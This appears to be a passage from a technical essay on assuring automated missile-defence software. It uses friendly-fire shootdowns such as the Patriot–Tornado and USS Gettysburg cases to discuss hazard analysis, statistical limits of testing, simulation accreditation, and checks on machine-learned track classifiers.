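- **Training.** The crew had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that the software might have reclassified the track if they had waited.
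- **The route.** The Tornado followed the approved speeds and heights for its approach, but the inquiry suggested that it might have flown a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

The inquiry did not blame the Patriot crew. A British missile unit that routinely checked the IFF of departing aircraft had not reported a fault. It isn't clear whether the unit missed the fault or the fault appeared later.

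Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. McCarthy calls this code a double-check that the crew should have had. But if a power fault had silenced the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered on the second code either. A fault tree would show that both codes depend on the same transponder's power supply, so the second code gives no protection if that supply fails.

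In early April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, which is harder to explain than mistaking a landing jet for an anti-radiation missile. Those two can look somewhat alike, but a ballistic missile falls much more steeply than a jet normally flies.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the radars had been tracking false targets. Several Patriot radars of the same type were operating near each other, so a pulse from one could bounce off an aircraft and reach a second, which might treat it as an echo of its own pulse. Because the pulse arrived at the wrong moment, the second radar would calculate the wrong distance and show a false target beyond the real aircraft. In some arrangements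 of radars and aircraft, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would look like those of a ballistic missile.

Postol's explanation is a guess, as his title says. He shows that the geometry could work, using estimated positions for the batteries, but he doesn't have the recordings that would show whether it happened. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't mention the idea and says only that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The full report is classified. The idea is still worth adding to a hazard list, because the problem could occur with every radar working correctly, and a test of a single battery would never reveal it.

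### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board identified three general shortfalls, the first of which was in identification friend or foe (IFF). The encrypted mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that there had never been enough determination to fix the problem.

The second was poor links between systems. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links to share their tracks routinely and the means to match them. These were "simply not there", though people tended to assume they were. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak. Aircrews also had trouble identifying Patriot, and in a third incident a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

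The third was that the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. The Army's own study of Patriot operators also criticised this habit. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, with new displays, software and training.

More human control would have helped prevent the Tornado shootdown only if the Patriot crew had also had better information. The crew already made the decision to fire, based on a hostile label and the lack of an IFF reply, with no outside source to contradict either. A working link to the battalion might have told them that a friendly aircraft was landing.

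The table shows where STPA's questions might have led an analyst before the war.

| Cause | Question that leads to it | Did a part fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The missile rule also fitted a landing jet | Could "fire" be given wrongly, because a friendly aircraft meets the rule? | No |
| The Tornado's IFF was silent and its crew did not know | Could "fire" be given wrongly, because an aircraft cannot answer? | Probably |
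| The battery had no outside air picture | Could "fire" be given wrongly, because feedback is missing? | No, the equipment had not arrived |
| The crew had learned to fire quickly | Could "fire" come too early, before the label settles? | No |
| Planners ignored the batteries when they set the approach route | Could "fire" be given wrongly, because two commands have not coordinated? | No |
| The battalion could reach the battery only through a slow radio relay | Could "hold fire" come too late? | No, the equipment had not arrived |
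| Radars may have created a false missile (Postol's guess) | Could "fire" be given wrongly, because the target does not exist? | No |

Only the IFF fault would fit easily into a search for broken parts. Even there, the missing cockpit warning was a matter of design.

McCarthy had the benefit of hindsight. He was investigating an accident, using a version of Leveson's method designed for that purpose, and he already had the RAF's findings. Several of his recommendations repeat the inquiry's. An analyst in 2002 would have had a much longer list of possible harms, and might not have put shooting down a landing Tornado near the top.

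The method's clearest contribution is a reason to keep investigating up the chain of command. McCarthy asks why the battalion let a battery operate with only one way to identify friendly aircraft, and why the air and land headquarters did not coordinate better even though each had liaison staff at the other. He could not fully answer either question from the published reports. They are still the right questions to ask, because the people who could have kept the battery switched off or rerouted the Tornado were not at the battery's console.

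Finding a hazard is also no use if nobody acts on it. The military already knew from exercises that its IFF was unreliable, so more analysis would not have uncovered that problem any sooner. A hazard log should therefore record who is responsible for each hazard, when they must deal with it, and who has the authority to stop the system being used if they don't.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. As two F/A-18 Super Hornets returned to land on the carrier, the cruiser mistook them for anti-ship missiles and fired at both.

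Air Force Times reconstructs the incident from the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The two men in the first jet watched the missile climb, then turn towards them, and ejected just before it hit. The second crew tried to outrun the missile fired at them, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Both crews survived. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

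Equipment had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had become unreliable and had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's IFF also failed on and off, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It sometimes showed old information or failed to match its replies to the tracks from other sensors. An intermittent fault is in one respect more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because the screen can look normal and a crew unaware of the fault has no reason to distrust it.

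The watch changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Other information should have shown them the aircraft were friendly. But people on the cruiser believed all the carrier's aircraft had landed, so anything still approaching looked suspicious.

Several ordinary events made this worse. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Earlier in the night, commanders had switched some of the returning strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain enough that he called his superiors. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating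 with it.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and a legal officer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown an enemy missile. But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so the order would have had to come very quickly to prevent the shot at the second jet. An analyst asking whether "hold fire" could come too late would want to know who may give that order, on which radio channel, and how long it takes in a noisy control room.

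The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain a clear one, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the carrier's group.

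The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. It lists too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged a mistake firmly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. But TWZ reported that a Navy officer said the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. Officials said all four accidents on the carrier's deployment were preventable despite the constant fighting, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). That is probably true, but the people responsible for the software were among those best placed to prevent this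 one.

The Gettysburg case is useful for judging automated systems even though a person decided to fire. A fully automatic weapon that used the same faulty IFF and the same "unknown" label could have made the same mistake, even without anyone missing a warning during the handover. A better classifier would not have solved the problem if its inputs were stale.

For the example battery, the case suggests at least three constraints. The console must show whether IFF is working, so that crews don't have to rely on a conversation at the end of a shift to find out. The incoming crew must confirm the condition of every radar and link before taking control. Nobody may treat the sky as empty of friendly aircraft until someone has confirmed that they have all returned.

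### Three jets over Kuwait

Before engineers can learn about a weapon from an accident, they have to establish that the weapon was involved, which can be hard, as the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 shows. CENTCOM said that day that the cause was under investigation. Its phrase "Kuwaiti air defenses" could cover anything from a missile battery to a fighter on patrol, but many readers would think of a battery. A day later, TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* noted that rumours had pointed to a ground-based system. Kuwait owns Patriot batteries, so anyone who remembered the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 had reason to suspect one.

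By 3 March, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads had hit the jets from behind. Video seemed to show that one jet had lost both its tail fins. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites the Wall Street Journal's account that the Kuwaiti pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace.

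These accounts rest on unnamed sources and preliminary information, and the physical clues are only suggestive. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' IFF was switched on. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data compiled by the US Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire. That supports friendly fire as the cause but does not identify the weapon. No final investigation report appears to have been published by early October 2026.

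The shootdown would be evidence about classification rules and the time allowed for human objection if a Patriot battery in automatic mode had fired. If a pilot fired, it is not evidence of whether the battery's software can tell an F-15E from a missile, and a campaigner who had cited it as proof that automatic air defence is unsafe would have to withdraw the example. A supplier could also misuse the case as proof that people are the less reliable part of the system, although a pilot can act on a wrong label from a radar or a ground controller.

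STPA helps guard against this mistake because it requires the analyst to identify who gave the command before asking why. For Kuwait, the analyst should record the controller as "unconfirmed, probably a pilot" and leave the case out of any count of failures by ground-based systems. The case can still raise a question about the example battery. If drones attacked the base while allied fighters were overhead, who would tell the battery and the fighters about each other, and what would each do if that message did not arrive?

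## Testing: how much evidence is enough

Hazard analysis can list the ways the example battery might fire at a friendly jet, but testers still have to find out how often each one happens. Lugo and Davis (2026) point out in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* that AI components respond to so many inputs and conditions that exhaustive testing is infeasible. Testers therefore have to run a sample of cases and work out what conclusions the results support.

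### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the software labels a friendly track hostile. If the tracks are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a run with no failures would be less than 1 in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

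To show that the battery meets its target of 2.5 false calls per million friendly tracks, the rate at which 99% of its hostile calls would be right, testers therefore need 3 ÷ 0.0000025 = 1.2 million friendly tracks without an error. If the base produces 400 friendly tracks a day, the test would take 3,000 days, or just over eight years.

A single error makes the test much longer:

| False calls seen | Tracks needed to support 2.5 per million | Time at 400 tracks a day |
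|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 million | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.9 million | 13 years |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 17 years |
| 3 | 3.1 million | 21 years |

The testers must choose a row of the table before they start. A team that keeps extending the test until the results look good will pass bad software more than 5% of the time. If the engineers fix the fault behind an error, they have new software, and strictly speaking the test count goes back to zero.

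Good software can also fail the test. Software that only just meets the target would average three false calls in 1.2 million tracks, so it would rarely finish the test without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to make only about 0.09 false calls per million tracks, roughly 1/28 of the target rate.

### Why real tracks count for less

The same few dozen jets use the same runway in the same weather, and software that follows fixed steps will treat them nearly alike. The 400th landing of the day adds little to the 399th. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition by calculating an effective number of trials:

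Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tracks in each group, such as one day's traffic, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a group are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (either every track in a group is wrong or none is). With 400 tracks a day and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 5. The 1.2 million tracks therefore count as only about 240,000 independent ones, and a run with no false calls supports an upper limit of 12.5 per million, five times the target.

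If a test run produces no errors, the assessor has to estimate ρ from near misses, such as friendly tracks that scored close to the hostile threshold.

The average also doesn't show the error rate for the aircraft that matter most. If one friendly track in 1,000 belongs to an aircraft in trouble, with a dead transponder or a damaged wing, 1.2 million tracks include only 1,200 of them. Even if the system makes no errors on those, the upper limit on its error rate for such aircraft is 0.25%, or 2,500 per million.

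### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 set out how little testing alone can prove about very reliable software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the standard for critical aircraft systems, roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying assumes that the programs fail independently, and showing this would take just as much testing.

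In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program. After it has run for a certain time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. They concluded that neither good design practice nor experience with similar products could add enough evidence to justify claims of the extremely high dependability that aviation wanted.

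The battery's target is much less extreme. At 400 tracks a day, 2.5 false calls per million tracks is one every 1,000 days, and testers could gather enough evidence for that rate with enough bases and time. Missed missiles are harder to test for because missiles are so rare. Showing that the software misses fewer than 1% of them takes 300 missile tracks with none missed, and few units will ever see that many.

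### Live intercepts

In a live intercept test, a crew fires a real interceptor at a real target. No other test exercises everything from the radar to the collision, and it can expose faults that nobody thought to simulate. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives the results of these tests up to August 2021. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system against long-range missiles.

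| System | Intercepts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GMD, since 1999 | 12 | 19 |
| Aegis | 44 | 55 |
| THAAD | 16 | 16 |
| Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor, since 2001 (by subtraction) | 31 | 36 |
| All interceptors that destroy their target by collision, since 2001 | 92 | 112 |

A GMD test in December 2023 was the system's 13th intercept, according to American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023). That would bring the record above to 13 out of 20, if no attempt failed in between. An Aegis ship later hit a medium-range missile with the SM-6, an interceptor that had failed in two tests in 2021, according to Wright's *MDA Test Successfully Intercepts Ballistic Missile Target*, written for the agency. The ship fired two interceptors at the target, so the result is weaker evidence of how a single shot would perform.

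THAAD's perfect record of 16 successes in a row is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%. GMD's 13 successes in 20 tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 85%. Even those ranges hold only if every test measured the same system, and the agency redesigned the interceptor during the test programme.

The success rate also depends on which tests are counted. The agency lists eight GMD failures, but 12 successes in 19 attempts would mean only seven. The figures add up if the total leaves out a December 2004 test, in which an intercept was not an official objective, and counts both interceptors fired in a 2019 test. The interceptor in the 2004 test did not launch because of a "problematic software configuration", a kind of failure that someone assuring software would want to count. The agency also excludes tests in which the target malfunctioned, which is fairer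 because those tests provide no evidence about the defence.

A live test checks people as well as equipment. The Missile Defense Agency attributes two of the 11 Aegis failures to operator error, and in one of those two the ship never fired.

These results help us judge how often the battery misses missiles, but none of them measures false engagements. Every attempt in the table had a real target, so a system that fired at anything in the sky could have achieved the same score.

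Live tests are expensive and slow. GMD's May 2017 test, its first against a target imitating an intercontinental missile, cost about $244 million. In the 2022 fiscal year the agency carried out six of the nine flight tests it had originally planned, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. An earlier audit, covered in Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020), found that only 37% of tests over the previous decade happened on schedule.

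### How far the tests were scripted

Critics say the successes came under easy conditions. John Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that each GMD test was "highly scripted to maximize success". He said that crews knew the timing in advance, the weather and time of day suited the interceptor, and the decoys were simple. The public record supports him on the time of day, at least for the early tests. A table in Lewis and Grego (2021), *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, shows that in the first seven tests, between 1999 and 2002, every interceptor launched between 2:22 and 4:39 p.m. local time.

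Tierney's organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, also scored GMD tests against nine criteria of operational realism. In an undated page written before the 2017 test, it found that no test had met all nine. The highest-scoring test, in December 2008, at least partly met eight, but its decoys failed to deploy. In two later tests the decoys worked but the interceptor failed.

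Critics sometimes overstate their case. The American Physical Society's *US Missile Defense System is Unreliable Even in Idealized Testing Conditions* (2022), a sheet written to persuade members of Congress, claims that GMD failed "nearly half" its tests. By the agency's count, GMD failed 37% of them, or 40% with the omitted test included.

The Pentagon's own test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), makes a similar complaint in more careful language. DOT&E judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the people who develop them. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its chapter on missile defence for the 2025 fiscal year, says that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability "rather than for operational realism". DOT&E has reported this since 2022.

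Some scripting is justified in missile defence tests. Range staff have to clear ships and aircraft from a large area of ocean, so somebody must know when the target will fly. An early test of whether the interceptor separates from its booster also needs controlled conditions. Scripting becomes a problem when officials use such a test as evidence of performance in war. DOT&E concludes that GMD can defend the United States against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society says that no system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats. These two judgements are closer than they sound, because the physicists expect an enemy to use more than simple countermeasures.

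Tests have become more demanding in some respects. DOT&E reported that in the 2024 fiscal year an Aegis ship engaged two short-range ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles at the same time.

### Real hardware, simulated targets

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the system's real computers to a simulator that supplies artificial radar signals. For the example battery, testers could present eight missiles at once, repeat the attack a hundred times and break a different link each time. No interceptor leaves its launcher, so the main costs are the simulator and the staff who run it. This is the best way to measure the slowest response time and to test how the system handles the corrupted and duplicated messages that could fire the wrong launcher.

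Testing real hardware with simulated signals misleads when those signals are cleaner than real ones. A simulated jet may never have a bent antenna or fly through a flock of birds. The simulator must also keep up with the hardware, and DOT&E reports that the agency has sometimes struggled to run its more complex models in real time.

Some tests combine a live target with a simulated shot. In June 2025 a radar in Alaska tracked a target that imitated an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the engagement, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* (2025). This tests the radar and the data link against a real object but does not test the interceptor.

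Most missile defence testing is now done without firing a real interceptor. DOT&E lists 22 test events in the 2025 fiscal year, and crews fired interceptors at targets in only three.

### Replaying combat

Recordings of real attacks show enemy missiles that no test range can copy exactly. Engineers can run new software on the recordings and compare its labels with what each object turned out to be. American programmes already learn a good deal from combat data. Collins (2026), the general who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the agency had delivered 15 quick software updates to Aegis ships, using lessons from the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. Israel and the United States have also used combat experience to design live tests of David's Sling, an Israeli interceptor system, according to the agency's *Israel and U.S. Successfully Complete Series of David's Sling Tests*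 (2026).

Replay is limited because the recording reflects the old software's actions. If the new software would have fired ten seconds earlier, the rest of the recording is wrong, because there would have been an explosion in the sky and one fewer interceptor on the launcher. Replay is therefore good evidence of how well the software labels objects, but poor evidence of how it would perform over a whole battle. The old system also controlled where the radar pointed, so the recording omits any missile that system didn't detect.

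Someone must also establish what happened, which is difficult in war. The Pentagon's first reports on Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War were very favourable, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline* says congressional auditors found only 9% of intercept attempts "reliably successful". That figure covers only the engagements with the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead, so the true success rate could have been higher, but the records were too poor to show by how much.

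The record of more recent fighting is just as uncertain. Collins told Congress that the defence network was "performing exactly as intended" against Iran, but gave no count of hits and misses. DOT&E credited Patriot with only "some capability" against a group of missiles during Iran's 2025 attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and said it has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance. An assessor should give little weight to a combat record that the responsible test office cannot examine.

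### Running silently beside the fielded system

Staff can test new software at a working base by giving it the live radar feed but no connection to a launcher. The software labels every track and logs when it would have fired. Staff then compare the log with the airfield's record of who was flying.

Real air traffic provides the most useful evidence available on false calls, because it includes broken transponders and pilots who stray off the route. Each extra track costs almost nothing, and ten bases could collect in ten months what one base would collect in eight years. The main burdens are the wait and the work of checking the log against flight records.

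Silent running gives almost no evidence of how the system handles missiles, since most bases never see one. It also can't show how a crew would react to the new labels, because nobody acts on them. The traffic it records is peacetime traffic, which is calmer than wartime traffic. An assessor should also check that the system is physically unable to fire during silent running, with no cable or network route that could turn a logged decision into a fire command.

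### How a simulation earns trust

In a pure simulation, the radar, the missile, the interceptor and sometimes the crew are all software, so a team can run it a million times overnight. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says simulation is unavoidable because live testing in every combat scenario "is simply not feasible", but that testers must compare simulated predictions with physical tests.

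A million simulated runs can't be counted as a million trials under the rule of three, because they reduce only the uncertainty about what the model predicts, not the uncertainty about whether the model is right. If the modellers forgot that a damaged jet flies low and fast, every run will contain the same mistake.

Comparing a simulation with a live shot works best when modellers write down their predictions beforehand. They give a range for how far away the radar will first detect the target, how long the software will take to classify it and where the interceptor will meet it. If they call these 90% ranges, about 18 of every 20 measurements should fall inside. If only 12 do, the model is wrong or the modellers are overconfident. Matching a test that has already happened is much weaker evidence, because engineers can adjust a model until it fits. Agreement also supports the model only near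 the conditions tested, so a simulation that predicts single missiles well may still fail on a group of eight.

A model is accredited when an independent body has examined such evidence and accepts the model for a stated purpose. DOT&E says that the Missile Defense Agency has sped up accreditation but still lacks an accredited model of Patriot. It also lacks a validated model of the debris from an interception. Lacking that debris model would affect the example battery's second shot, when the software has to decide whether a falling object is a warhead or a piece of one.

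The agency was building a simulation of the whole American missile defence system, from first detection to last interception, but it withdrew the funding in the 2024 fiscal year and has not restored it. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

Testers cannot compare a simulated threat with live results if nobody has observed the real one. DOT&E has warned since 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency can develop targets and models to represent them. It recommends parametric targets, which are simulated missiles whose speed, radar echo and manoeuvres testers can vary over a wide range. Testers then search for the combinations that defeat the defence. This changes the claim from "the battery can stop the enemy's new missile" to something like "the battery can stop missiles that fly slower than 900 metres per second and turn no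 harder than a given limit". Intelligence analysts can later judge whether the new missile falls within those limits. If they are wrong, reviewers can at least see from the assurance case which assumption failed.

### Golden Dome's first tests

Golden Dome's first two large tests were mostly about software. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said they were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to strain the test ranges more than ever before (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Companies watched, including some without a Golden Dome contract. Officials called the results promising but published no scores, so outsiders can't tell what the tests demonstrated.

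Starting with command software is reasonable because missing links often contributed to past shootdowns. Gibson said his office wants "to learn where failure is", which is the right aim for an early test. He plans larger tests over the following year, if Congress funds them.

The Missile Defense Agency leads the testing. Collins promises opportunities to test at least every quarter, with flight, ground and cyber tests combined. Testing this often helps find faults but builds statistical evidence slowly. Ten quarterly tests without a failure would still allow a failure rate of 26%, and each test would probably involve different software.

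### The office that checks the tests

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and argued that such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programmes. Press reports citing unnamed officials linked the order to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome's testing.

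It is not clear enough how much of Golden Dome DOT&E will oversee. DOT&E reviews the Missile Defense Agency's test plan, which covers many of the parts that Golden Dome will use. In December 2024 it rejected a version of that plan because there weren't enough resources for future flight tests. But its 2025 chapter mentions Golden Dome only as an architecture in early planning and does not list it as a programme under separate review.

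The office's leadership now emphasises speed. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in the introduction to the annual report that testers may need to reduce or even eliminate the barriers between contractor, development and operational tests. Sharing data early can catch faults while they are cheap to fix. But more of the evidence then comes from people with an interest in the result, which makes independent review more valuable. DOT&E observed five of the 22 missile defence events in its 2025 list. Some of those events came before the cuts, and the office can also work from test data, so the figure alone does not show that the cuts weakened oversight. Where the Army withholds the data, as it does for Patriot, the office can neither observe the tests nor work from their data.

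### A test plan for the example battery

No single official document explains how to test software like the battery's. Lugo and Davis found that American guidance on AI is spread over several supplementary documents, so each programme office has to interpret it. A reasonable plan would use each source of evidence for the purpose it suits best.

| Evidence | Amount | Result required | What it supports |
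|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running at ten similar bases for a year | 1.46 million friendly tracks | No false hostile calls | At most 10 false calls per million ordinary tracks, after dividing by 5 for repeated traffic |
| Planned flights by friendly aircraft with silent transponders or unusual approaches | 300 varied flights | No false hostile calls | A false-call rate of at most 1% for such aircraft |
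| Real hardware with simulated missiles | 1,000 missile tracks | No more than 10 missed | At most 1.7% missed, if the simulated missiles are realistic |
| Replay of recorded attacks | All recordings that the developers have not used | Labels about as accurate as in the hardware tests | The simulated missiles resemble real ones |
| Live shots | 10 | Detection, timing and interception within the predicted ranges | The whole chain works, and the models predict it |
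| Pure simulation | As many runs as needed | An explanation for every failure | Where the battery's limits lie |

At least two of the live shots should include an unmanned aircraft that imitates a returning jet while the battery is in automatic mode. The battery passes only if it hits the missile and does not fire at the aircraft. Two trials prove little statistically, but they would allow testers to record a wrongful shot during live firing.

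The first two rows combine into one limit. If one friendly aircraft in 1,000 is in trouble, a 1% error rate on those aircraft adds 10 false calls per million tracks to the 10 from ordinary traffic, for a total of 20. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is at least 90%. The one-in-1,000 figure would have to be confirmed from airfield records.

The battery's assurance case could then include the claim that, in traffic like that at the ten bases, the software makes no more than 20 false hostile calls per million friendly tracks and misses no more than 1.7% of missiles of the simulated types. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each missile, at least 92% of its hostile calls would be right. That is enough for a government that considers a wrongful shot ten times worse than a missed missile, because its threshold is 91%. It is far too low for one that considers a wrongful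 shot 99 times worse. Showing a rate of 2.5 per million in the same way would take more than four years at all ten bases without an error, and well over 1,200 of the planned flights.

The claim holds only while the software remains unchanged after testing, which matters most for learned components. It is also based on peacetime traffic. Exercises can imitate many jets taking off under attack, but they produce few tracks. An exercise with 3,000 friendly tracks and no false calls would support a limit of 1,000 false calls per million friendly tracks, 50 times the limit claimed for peacetime.

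## Checking components that learned from data

The test plan for the example battery covers only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so testers could use it whether an engineer wrote the classification rules or a program fitted them to data. But a learned component needs extra checks because assessors have no written rules to read.

Suppose the classifier is a neural network. It takes measurements of a track, such as speed, height and echo strength, and multiplies them by weights, which are numbers set during training. It adds up the results, repeats similar arithmetic in several more layers, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The code is a short loop of multiplication and addition. An engineer could read every line and still not know why the network scored a landing jet as a missile, because the reason lies in the combined effect of thousands of weights.

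This makes the standard code tests ineffective. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) gives the example of modified condition/decision coverage, which programmes use on their riskiest software. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "fast and descending steeply", they would try a fast track that stays level and a slow one that descends steeply. A network has no such readable conditions, and it runs all its code when processing almost any single track.

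The network may also learn to tell real echoes from simulated ones, rather than friendly aircraft from missiles. The base supplies 400 real friendly tracks a day and almost no missile tracks, so the developers will probably train the network on real aircraft and simulated missiles. If the simulator's noise is slightly too smooth, the network can identify simulated missiles by that smoothness, and it will do very well in any test that uses the same simulator. It could then classify a real missile as friendly because the missile's track has real noise.

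Opponents also adapt. The claim that the battery misses no more than 1.7% of missiles applies to the average over simulated missiles that testers chose, and opponents won't choose their attacks at random from that set. If an opponent finds a way of flying missiles that causes errors, the miss rate for those attacks could be far above 1.7%.

### The case for a learned classifier

Written rules fail on new threats too. In 2003, the Patriot's rule for identifying missiles was so broad that the Tornado matched it, but a rule narrowed to Iraq's known missiles would have missed any unexpected ones. A network can combine dozens of weak clues, including differences that no engineer could put into words, so it may distinguish a landing jet from a diving missile where a rule based on speed and angle cannot.

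Being able to read the code also provides less assurance than it seems to. The Patriot rule would probably have passed code analysis, since the RAF inquiry criticised it for being too broad. An opponent who works out a fixed rule can plan around it until it changes, whereas developers can retrain a network on recordings of the opponent's new behaviour, if they have any.

Nagy and Sivapragasam, by contrast, want developers to justify using machine learning at all, and to write ordinary code wherever it meets the need. Under both positions, the practical test is to run the rules and the network on the same tracks and compare their errors. If, in every important condition, the network makes fewer false calls and misses no more missiles, its lack of readable rules is a weak reason to reject it.

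### Stating the envelope and tracing the data

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which the evidence shows that the system works, and in which its owners may use it. The example battery's might read:

- up to eight missiles at once, each flying at 900 metres per second or less
- friendly aircraft of the types that flew from the ten test bases
- rain no heavier than a stated rate
- a working IFF interrogator, and the same radar software that produced the test tracks.

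The battery or its crew must be able to detect when conditions leave the operating envelope. For example, a limit of "no heavy jamming" works only if something measures the jamming.

Next, assessors trace where the training data came from. Nagy and Sivapragasam supply good questions for this. Did the data come from real events, simulation or both? Are there enough? Will an independent group review the training and test data? What happens if a message into the network arrives corrupted, and did the training data include such messages? An assessor of the example battery should add two more:

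- **Who decided the labels?** If a crew's guess in combat became the "correct" answer, the network has learned to repeat the guess.
- **Do the training and test sets share flights?** Two tracks of the same jet on the same afternoon are nearly identical, so having one in each set makes the test too easy.

The developers can check for the simulator problem by training a second network to tell real friendly aircraft from simulated ones. If this network succeeds easily, simulated data is recognisably different from real data, and the classifier could be relying on that difference. Simulating friendly aircraft as well as missiles helps, because both classes then include simulated examples. The few real missile recordings are most valuable in the test set.

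### Testing by condition

A learned component's errors tend to cluster in conditions that were rare in its training data. Suppose testers run 100,000 friendly tracks through the network and it wrongly labels 100 of them hostile, an average of 1 in 1,000.

| Condition | Friendly tracks | False calls | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, clear weather | 90,000 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary traffic, heavy rain | 9,000 | 21 | About 1 in 430 |
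| Damaged aircraft or silent transponder | 1,000 | 70 | 1 in 14 |

The average matches none of the three rows, and the aircraft that most need protection fare worst. A supplier could halve the average by removing 50 of the false calls, but if most of those came from the other two rows, the bottom row would remain almost as bad.

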